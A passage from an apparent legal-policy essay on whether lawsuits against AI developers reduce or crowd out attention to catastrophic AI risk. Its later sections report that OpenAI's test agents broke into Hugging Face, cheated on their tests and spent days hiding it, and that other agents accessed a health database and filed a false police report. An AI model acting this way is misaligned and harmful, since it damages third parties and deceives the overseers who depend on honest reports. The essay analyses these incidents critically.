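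The legal outcome partly supports Young's worry. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber did face civil liability and settled with members of the victim's family within two weeks, but the settlement meant that no jury ruled on the decision about the brake. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses the same crash to show that even a detailed investigation may not establish whether human oversight, sensor programming or a wider flaw in the system caused a death.

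Still, most of the pressure in this case came from inside one company, and a company can be negligent in how it pushes its engineers. A harm with a structural cause can therefore still be grounds for a lawsuit. Liability law is harder to apply when the pressure comes from competitors.

### A race to cut testing

Suppose three developers each test new models for twelve weeks before release. Developer A cuts this to eight weeks so that it can launch first. B and C lose customers and cut their testing to six weeks. A responds by cutting further, and before long all three test for two weeks. Then C's agents wreck a hospital's computer systems through a fault that a twelve-week test would probably have caught.

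To win a negligence claim, the hospital has to prove that the defendant owed it reasonable care (duty), that the defendant failed to take that care (breach), that the failure led to the injury (causation), and that the injury is a loss the law recognises (damage).

The hospital has a good case against C. Duty should be fairly easy to establish, because C could foresee that faulty agents would damage other people's computers, and the damage is obvious. C will argue that it did not breach its duty because everyone tested for two weeks. Following industry custom helps a defendant but is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

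Causation may be harder to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it can be difficult to trace a harm to a specific design choice, especially since companies don't publish everything about how they manage risks. Legislatures can make causation easier to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive recognises that injured people are badly placed to gather evidence about AI.

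If the hospital sued A for starting the race, it could easily show only damage, and only because the accident has already happened. A has to take care that its own products don't injure people, but it generally has no duty to protect strangers from a competitor's product. A's short tests may have been careless towards its own users, but the hospital was not one of them, and launching before a rival is ordinary competition. The hospital would also struggle to show that A caused the accident, because C's executives made their own decision and B might have started the race a month later if A had kept to twelve weeks.

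Tort law can hold every participant in a race liable for harm that one of them directly causes. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two young drivers raced on a public road in Delaware. One lost control and hit an oncoming car, while the other stopped without touching it, and the court held both liable. But racing on a public road is itself negligent, and those drivers did it together. Developers usually respond to each other's launches without any agreement, and the law encourages companies to compete. If the three developers had agreed to cut testing, the hospital would have a much better argument against A.

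Weil has more faith in liability than most, but he concedes that it can't cover some risks of this kind. He imagines a leading developer that publishes details of how it trained a model. The details help slower companies catch up, so the leading companies hurry and take less care. He considers the connection between the publication and any later injury too indirect for a lawsuit, and thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the developer that published the details liable.

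Individual developers in a race may still have done wrong. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah remarks that the word "structural" suggests a problem for which no particular person or organisation was to blame. But each developer in the example chose to test less and may have been negligent towards the people its own model endangered. The law can hold each developer liable for such negligence, though it can't easily hold A liable for the pressure A put on C.

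### Losing influence without an identifiable wrong

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that courts would be even less able to handle. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI systems could do the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already the case in some oil-rich states. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make the change harder to resist.

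All of this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner and companies and governments only followed their ordinary incentives. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss of human influence could be permanent and might end in extinction.

In a hypothetical case, an employer replaces its bookkeeper with an AI system. Most other firms do the same over the next decade, and later they let AI systems decide whom to hire and where to invest. The bookkeeper sues the developer for her share of humanity's loss of influence.

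She would struggle to establish duty, because a developer has no duty to refrain from selling something that does her job more cheaply. American courts also generally reject negligence claims for financial losses that involve no injury or property damage. Breach would be hard to show too, because the system keeps accurate books and it is hard to name a precaution that the developer left out.

Under strict liability, a worker suing an AI developer would not have to identify a careless act. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as a way to help plaintiffs when complicated technology makes causation or foreseeability hard to establish. But the worker would still have to connect the developer's product to her loss, and if that developer had never existed, her employer would have bought from another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for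 Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise does not trace gradual loss of control in general to a single agent or defining event.

Courts have sometimes found a way around this difficulty. In 1980 California's Supreme Court heard a case brought by women who blamed their illnesses on a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. They couldn't tell which company had made the pills, and the court allowed them to recover damages from several manufacturers according to market share. A court could in principle divide damages among AI developers in the same way, but the women in the California case had a recognised injury and a product they said was dangerous.

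The bookkeeper may not even have lost money. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they may live well but lose their say over the economy. In the second case, the state might pay her a generous income. Courts don't award damages for having less influence over society, so her claim fails on all four elements.

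A plaintiff would also struggle to win damages from a government that had replaced its officials and police with AI. Weil points out that many governments are immune from such suits by default, and that officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages. Waiting for clearer harm before suing might not help either. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems could come to draft legislation and help decide cases, which might make the courts harder for people to use.

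Their proposals include measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and coordinating between countries. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Lawsuits can't replace these measures, but they don't necessarily obstruct them. The bookkeeper's hopeless case doesn't hinder anyone campaigning for a tax on AI revenue. As with harms too large for a developer to pay for, lawsuits would divert attention only if people mistook successful ones for sufficient protection.

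### Keeping liability where it fits

Young called liability indispensable to a legal system, and said that factory managers who break labour law should face punishment. She meant her social connection model to complement liability. On her view, the hospital should sue C, and everyone with some power over the race should also work to end it.

Young's own model has a weakness that matters for AI. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* (2014) objects that it plays down culpability, in this case that of American voters who re-elected George W. Bush during the Iraq war. The paper also argues that she gave a new reason for holding people responsible, not a separate kind of responsibility. A developer might find it convenient to share responsibility with its customers, its competitors and the voting public. Senator Hawley has raised a similar concern, complaining that AI companies avoid blame.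 Young can reply that responsibility grows with power, and that a company that decides how long to test a model has far more power than its customers. But she left open how to work out each party's share, whereas a court can order a particular company to pay a specific sum.

### Can lawsuits slow the build-up of smaller harms?

A more ambitious reply is that catastrophe and present-day harm are not separate problems. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived. She compares this to the way emissions that each seem minor add up to climate change.

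Her main illustration is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and rights violations. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or their governments, and regional conflicts grow into wars. If catastrophe could happen this way, a company that prevents today's harms is also reducing long-run risk, and the diversion claim is much weaker.

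The accumulation argument supports liability only to the extent that lawsuits address the harms that accumulate. The table shows how ordinary tort law applies to the harms in her scenario.

| Harm in the scenario | Who might have a claim | What would probably escape the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A user whom a chatbot encouraged to harm himself | Propaganda that slightly shifts millions of opinions |
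| Digital insecurity | A company whose computers an agent damaged | Attacks by criminals whom nobody can identify |
| Biological weapons | Victims of an attack, if a developer ignored a known danger | Losses larger than the developer's wealth |
| Surveillance and loss of trust | Someone whom police arrested because of a faulty face match | People who censor themselves in case someone is watching |
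| Economic upheaval | Investors who lost money to a trading system that its seller had misdescribed | Mass unemployment, or a crash that many trading systems cause together |
| Violations of rights | An applicant whom a biased hiring system turned down | Small injustices that differ too much for a joint lawsuit |

In each row, the possible claim involves a large injury to an identifiable person, while most of the accumulation consists of small effects on a great many people. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI in the opinions of US federal courts, finds a similar mismatch between the harms the public experiences and the issues those courts resolve. It suggests that people may rarely be able to sue over disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Weil likewise expects few claims over AI that spreads misinformation or interferes with elections. The study can't show how much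 AI litigation there is overall, since most American tort cases go to state courts. But the rules of tort law would lead one to expect the pattern it finds.

Lawsuits might do more to prevent the event that triggers the collapse. A cyberattack on power grids would harm identifiable companies, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Pressure on developers to contain their agents could make such an attack less likely, even if the courts did little about the years of mistrust that would make it so destructive.

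Lawsuits can help even if they reduce only some AI harms. In an invented example, a society starts with 100 points of resilience and risks collapse once it falls to 40. Five kinds of AI harm each remove one point a year, and the society repairs two, so it reaches 40 after 20 years. If lawsuits halve two of the five harms, it loses two points a year instead of three and has 30 years. If it could repair four points a year, it would have 60 years without the lawsuits, and with them it would never fall to 40. The harms in this example don't affect each other, but Kasirzadeh expects real AI harms to amplify one another. In that case, reducing two of them would also help with the other three.

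Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the danger worse while neglecting the conflict and organised opposition that would hold it back. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues also consider whether people would notice and resist, and reply that growing corporate influence over politics and culture could defeat that resistance. But Jedlička is right that the outcome depends heavily on how people respond. Suing is one way to resist, and a family that wins a case over a chatbot may encourage others to organise even if they have no legal claim of their own.

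### When every competitor is liable

The hospital couldn't sue A for starting the race, but liability might have stopped the race anyway. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that countries often relieve competitive pressure at home through regulation and legal liability that apply to everyone. Similarly, Young says the usual argument for labour standards is that a decent employer need not fear a less scrupulous one if both must meet the same minimum.

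Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year when both test their models fully. If only one cuts testing, it takes $3 billion of business from the other but loses $2 billion through its model's failures, so it earns $11 billion and its rival earns $7 billion. If both cut testing, neither gains business and each earns $8 billion. Each developer earns $1 billion more by cutting testing, whatever its rival does, so both cut it and each earns $2 billion less than if both had tested fully.

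Now let injured people sue, and suppose this costs a developer that cuts testing an average of $1.5 billion a year.

| Developer's choice | Earnings if the rival tests fully | Earnings if the rival cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Test fully | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| Cut testing, no lawsuits | $11 billion | $8 billion |
| Cut testing, with lawsuits | $9.5 billion | $6.5 billion |

Testing fully is now the better choice in both columns, so the race stops. In this case, it is enough that each developer pays only for the injuries its own model causes, so no court has to decide what either developer did to the other.

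This depends on courts being able to make both developers pay. If victims can't collect from the rival, it still earns more by cutting its testing. The liable developer tests fully, earns $7 billion and loses customers to a less carefully tested model. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that some form of tort liability almost certainly already applies to the leading American developers for at least some harms, though the rules vary by state. Weil warns that strict rules could drive development abroad. A foreign company would still be liable for injuries it caused in the United States, but victims might be unable to collect if it had few assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

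The lawsuits also have to penalize the particular cuts that companies make to testing. Suppose both developers keep their tests for harmful advice to users, because families sue over it, but shorten their tests for loss of control. The $1.5 billion no longer applies to what they are cutting, and they keep racing to shorten the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk. They may even cut these tests more than before, because a company that still wants to launch early has fewer other tests to shorten. This effect of competition supports the diversion claim more clearly than any other. Whether it happens depends on how far the two kinds of testing overlap, as in the earlier example of a developer's safety budget.

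Liability also gives companies little reason to pay for safety research that their competitors can use. Once one developer finds a better way to control its models, the others can usually copy it, so each has an incentive to wait for someone else to do the research. Weil recommends funding this research through prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy.

Races between armed forces are harder still to limit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed. No court has authority over both sides, so they would have to negotiate limits themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take some hope from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War.

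## What lawsuits reveal and which legal rules they set

A lawsuit over one injury can affect people who have no part in it. During discovery, before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Those documents may show how a developer tests all its models. The judge's rulings can also become precedent, which later courts must follow or may at least consider. A family that sues over a chatbot may have no interest in catastrophic risk, but the evidence they uncover and the rules they win could still help reduce it.

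### The claim that OpenAI rushed its tests

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The suit was apparently the first wrongful-death claim against the company, according to Kazinform's *California parents file lawsuit against OpenAI following son’s death*. Much of their evidence consists of his conversations with ChatGPT.

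The parents also allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o, the model he used, to May 2024 to get ahead of Google, and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. Other plaintiffs filed seven suits in November 2025 that also accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o with inadequate safety, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

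The public evidence for this comes mainly from employees who spoke to journalists. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to rush their tests before the launch. One employee said "we basically failed at the process". Another said the team had done the tests in a week, which was enough time but not the best way to do them. OpenAI replied it had not cut corners. No internal test records from the suicide cases appear to have become public.

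The hurried tests were largely for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's report on GPT-4o covers the model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons, to persuade people, and to act on its own. If the parents' lawyers obtain the test schedule to show that OpenAI neglected its users, they will also learn how long the company spent testing for catastrophic risks.

The plaintiffs couldn't win their case on the schedule alone. They would have to show that better tests would have caught the fault that harmed Adam, which another month of weapons tests would not have done. They would need evidence that OpenAI planned, or should have planned, to test long conversations with people in distress. A judge might also decide that the weapons tests are irrelevant to a suicide and let OpenAI withhold those records.

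On the day the parents sued, OpenAI admitted in a blog post that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a filter underestimated how serious it was. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company's formal answer to the court denied causing Adam's death and blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. No court has found that OpenAI tested GPT-4o too little or that ChatGPT caused his death.

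### What other cases have brought out

Some sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety procedures comes from a lawsuit that did not involve an injury. Elon Musk, an early investor who now runs a competing AI company, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that former chief technology officer Mira Murati said in a deposition for that case that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. This is one former executive's account, but it concerns the same weakness that the Raines allege. A safety board that managers can bypass would not protect against catastrophe either.

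A state attorney general can demand documents before suing anyone. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*. An investigation into a present-day harm therefore produced a figure relevant to concerns about loss of control.

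However, the figure is hard to interpret. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported the incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. California complains that OpenAI refused to give details and mostly sent it blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

So far, people outside OpenAI have learned more about the break-in from voluntary cooperation than from subpoenas. The evaluator METR reviewed the incident, and its president, Chris Painter, told the Senate in September that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). But a developer that cooperates voluntarily chooses what to share and can stop at any time. In August,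 15 states wrote to OpenAI asking it to preserve all relevant documents and not to punish whistleblowers, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*. The letter makes it riskier for the company to delete anything a court might later request.

### Would companies stop writing things down?

Plaintiffs can only discover what a company has recorded. Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that a developer might choose not to investigate its models because the records could help plaintiffs. An invented example shows when that would make financial sense.

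A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a fault that will injure customers. Testing for the fault costs $5 million, and fixing it costs $150 million. If the fault injures people and the developer didn't know about it, the developer will owe $100 million. If the developer knew and did nothing, a jury will add punitive damages, bringing the total to $300 million.

Without the test, the developer expects to lose 20% of $100 million, or $20 million. If it runs the test and finds the fault, it will pay $150 million for the fix, because that is less than $300 million. The expected cost of testing is $5 million plus 20% of $150 million, or $35 million. The developer therefore expects to save $15 million by not testing.

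Now suppose juries treat a company that skips the test as harshly as one that ignores the result. Skipping the test then costs 20% of $300 million, or $60 million, so the developer runs it.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, think the law is closer to the second case. American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, so a developer that skips a test recommended in a respected voluntary standard may have trouble defending itself. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good safety records can greatly reduce a nuclear operator's exposure to liability. But they also describe how regulation in Japan before the Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

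The nuclear research is encouraging, but nuclear operators must keep extensive records whether or not they fear lawsuits. A company is also easier to blame for skipping a test if everyone agrees on what the test is. Developers have fairly clear ways to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about suicide, while researchers still disagree about how to test for loss of control. Fear of legal discovery is therefore more likely to discourage work on long-run risk than work on harm to users. A legislature could remove most of the temptation to avoid testing by requiring developers to run certain tests and keep the results.

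### What settlements keep hidden

Most lawsuits settle, which ends discovery. Courts often let companies hand over internal documents on condition that they stay confidential, so the public may never see what the plaintiffs' lawyers have read. If the plaintiffs want to settle, their lawyers can't hold out for publication just because it would help AI researchers.

Consolidation reduces this problem because plaintiffs in coordinated cases commonly share the documents they obtain. In early 2026, a California court placed 12 cases over ChatGPT, including the Raines', under one judge, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If OpenAI settled with one family, the others could go on using the same evidence. Lawyers described eight of the cases in their motion for consolidation, and five of those were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh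 Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The campaign group Tech Justice Law filed four more suits in October 2026 and expects them to join the proceeding.

State governments can go further and make publication a condition of settling. Minnesota's 1998 settlement required tobacco companies to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public, and researchers still use them. A similar agreement with an AI developer would need exceptions, because the results of testing a model's weapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon. But publishing the number of staff who worked on the test and any reasons managers gave for cutting it short would rarely be dangerous.

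### What the Garcia ruling decided

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead.

A judge who considers such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would offer a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide whether the chatbot was defective or whether it caused the boy's death.

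She did decide that the chatbot app could count as a product, which matters because product liability generally covers products and not services. Her ruling applied to Garcia's complaints about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not to complaints about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

Character.AI had also argued that its chatbot's words were speech that users had a constitutional right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, which left the question open for later in the case.

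Garcia was among the families who agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google early in 2026, so no jury considered the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but a decision by one federal trial judge doesn't bind any other court.

The same questions are open in the ChatGPT cases. OpenAI has described ChatGPT to the California court as a "software based service", and if the judge agrees, the product liability claims will probably fail. The families could still sue for negligence. OpenAI may invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them, although this is unlikely to work, according to National Law Review. Because the cases are in a state court, an appeal could produce a ruling that binds California's trial courts. Such a ruling would carry much more weight than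 *Garcia*.

### Would these rules help after a catastrophe?

Some chatbot cases raise questions that would matter even more after a large attack. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Their families allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Adams's estate sued in state court and Soelberg's in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the federal suit because of the state one, but in April 2026 he let it continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others is not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm.

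Adams was killed by someone else who used the chatbot, and the victims of a terrorist who used a model to plan an attack would be in a similar position. The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT failed to detect the threat in its conversations with the accused gunman. If courts decide that developers owe reasonable care to strangers whom their users might attack, victims of a biological weapon could rely on the same rule. But if courts accept OpenAI's argument in the Raine case that a user's misuse relieves the developer of responsibility, those victims would be worse off than if nobody had sued over a chatbot.

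The rule in *Garcia* would be less useful. Product liability usually applies to things a company sells or supplies to others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on experimental models in OpenAI's own tests, so the company could argue that the models were not products. A model may be most dangerous at this stage, before its developer has added the safeguards meant for the public. If product liability became the main source of pressure on developers, they would have more reason to make their public models safe than to contain the experimental ones.

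Some rules would have almost no use outside the kind of case that produced them. Four of the families in the ChatGPT cases argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a California law against encouraging suicide. A win on that point would help other bereaved families, but not a hospital whose computers an AI agent had wrecked.

If an appeal court held that a chatbot's output is protected speech, developers might use the decision against both lawsuits and laws that require them to make models refuse certain requests. The argument would be harder to extend to an agent that breaks into a computer, because free speech isn't usually a defense to a break-in.

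### A break-in without a willing victim

Hugging Face was the obvious plaintiff for a lawsuit over the July break-in, but it indicated that it would not take legal action. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, then agreed to buy it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Weil uses the same term for the kind of incident that he thinks should lead to punitive damages. His proposal depends on victims being willing to sue, and a company may have business reasons not to.

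Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a small non-profit, sued OpenAI instead on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told reporters that it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices that cost them money or property. LASST knows of no AI agent that has hacked it, but claims to qualify because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the Hugging Face break-in. The argument has some support, since California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on a similar basis in 2023.

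LASST also has to show that OpenAI did something unlawful or unfair. It alleges that the company broke a state law against knowingly accessing computers without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". A 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that their AI acted on its own. But LASST still has to prove the knowledge or willful blindness it alleges, which may be difficult if OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it.

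Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects existing laws to produce "a lot of confusing case law" on AI agents and thinks new legislation would be better. At the Senate hearing, he suggested that lawmakers consider strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a plaintiff would not have to prove what anyone knew.

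LASST is asking for an injunction, a court order that would forbid OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. It is not seeking damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The law already forbids such access, but if OpenAI violated a court order, the judge could punish it for contempt without another lawsuit. OpenAI has called the break-in serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

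### States that sue over both kinds of harm

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, mainly over harm to children and misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety. In September the state asked the judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Five of them had signed the August letter about Hugging Face.

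The eight states mostly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states' examples include encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice, bad tax advice, the collection of children's data, and agents that commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

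The table compares these suits with two more from November. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the requests in the last column.

| Who sued | Harms at the centre of the case | Order requested over advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, 1 June | Harm to children, misleading safety claims | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight |
| LASST, 29 September | The Hugging Face break-in | No unauthorised access to computers by OpenAI or its agents |
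| Eight states, 14 October | Consumer deception, harm to children, rogue agents | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| Four non-profits, 12 November | Incidents involving several companies' agents | No models at five companies more capable than their current best |
| California, 16 November | The Hugging Face break-in, misleading safety claims | Changes to how OpenAI develops and tests models |

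Arkansas also wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*.

These cases are some of the best evidence against the diversion claim. Officials who were already preparing to sue over harm to children used the same suits to ask for limits on self-improving AI. They also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give more of its computing power to safety research, apparently its 2023 promise to devote a fifth of that power to controlling superintelligent AI. Under consumer-protection law, a state may be able to penalise a company for a misleading promise about catastrophic risk even though no catastrophe has happened.

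This could go wrong in two ways. First, companies may promise less, since a developer that never announces a budget for long-run safety can't mislead anyone about it. Second, a combined lawsuit can lead to a settlement that covers only half of the case. OpenAI might offer a large payment and stricter age checks if the states drop their demands about self-improving models. Attorneys general who have spoken mostly about children could present that as a victory, and the part of the case about long-run risk would end without a ruling.

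### From break-ins to extinction

On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The plaintiffs explicitly use present-day incidents, starting with the Hugging Face break-in, to argue that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, AI agents also gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

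The plaintiffs then argue that the companies don't understand their models well enough to prevent such incidents, and that AI systems will only become more capable. If developers can't control today's systems, they argue, they will have even less control over systems that can improve themselves. To show the size of the danger, the plaintiffs quote industry leaders such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%.

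The incidents are good evidence that developers' containment can fail. They are much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is, because an agent that can break into a database may be very far from being able to kill everyone. Amodei's estimate doesn't settle how likely extinction is either, since a future can go very badly without everyone dying. But it is awkward for the defence to dismiss the danger as science fiction when the companies' own leaders have warned about it.

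Like LASST, the groups are suing under the Unfair Competition Law. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports their argument that the companies violate California's policies of developing advanced AI safely, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. They want a ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best. The ban would also cover AI that keeps improving itself without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*. Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

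Whitmer and LASST's outside law firm also represent the plaintiffs in this suit, which shows how lawyers can carry experience from a smaller case to a larger one. According to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*, the groups try to show that they have suffered a loss by claiming that the threat from advanced AI forced them to divert resources from other planned work. If they are right, AI risk has reduced the effort they can give to other problems, which is closer to the reverse claim than to the diversion claim.

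A judge would find the ban hard to enforce. A new model might be better at mathematics and worse at hacking than the old one, and someone would have to decide whether it was more capable overall. California judges can also decline to issue orders under this law if a case depends on complicated policy questions that a legislature or agency should settle. A ruling that private groups can't sue over AI risk at all would be worse for the plaintiffs' cause than no ruling, because companies could cite it against more modest suits.

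### California's public nuisance claim

California sued OpenAI four days later with a more conventional argument. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed the break-in on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He treats the break-in as ordinary corporate carelessness, which courts know how to handle. But the state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warn of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

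California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. The court might instead count every customer to whom OpenAI made a misleading statement, which would give a far larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The suit's public nuisance claim probably has the most bearing on long-run risk. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community. A court that finds one can order a company to remove the danger before everyone it threatens is hurt. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order requiring paint companies to pay to deal with lead paint in old houses, including houses where no child had yet fallen ill. Applied to AI, that reasoning would let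 a judge require better containment of an agent because of what it might do next.

Other courts have been more cautious. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against the drug company Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought nuisance law should not be used to regulate products. OpenAI could make a similar argument, though its agents broke into Hugging Face during its own tests, not after it had sold them.

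## Whether concern about one risk crowds out concern about another

Many people will see news reports about the complaints against OpenAI, though few will read the complaints themselves. If a report about a teenager's death leaves readers less concerned about loss of control, lawsuits could divert public attention from long-run risks even when the resulting rules and documents help reduce those risks.

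### Limited worry and limited attention

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber developed the hypothesis that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that someone who becomes more worried about losing her job will worry less about pollution, even if the air is as dirty as before. Weber wanted to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and researchers later applied the idea to climate change. After the recession of 2008, for instance, people expressed more doubt that climate change was real or serious.

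In 1992, the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu made a similar argument about the news agenda, treating it as a zero-sum game in which one issue gains attention only if others lose it. A half-hour news programme doesn't get longer when a war breaks out, so extra coverage of the war takes time from other stories. Audiences can also attend to only so much, which *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes as a limited "carrying capacity" for topics in the media.

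Neither theory is enough to establish the diversion claim. If a programme adds five minutes on a chatbot lawsuit, then on Zhu's account other stories lose five minutes, but those stories could be about football or house prices. AI as a whole would then get more airtime, and some of it might go to long-run risks.

A rival hypothesis is that worry about one risk spreads to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (2026) calls this "affect generalization" and presents it alongside the finite pool of worry. Someone who reads that a chatbot encouraged a boy to kill himself may become more suspicious of AI in general, including what it might do in twenty years.

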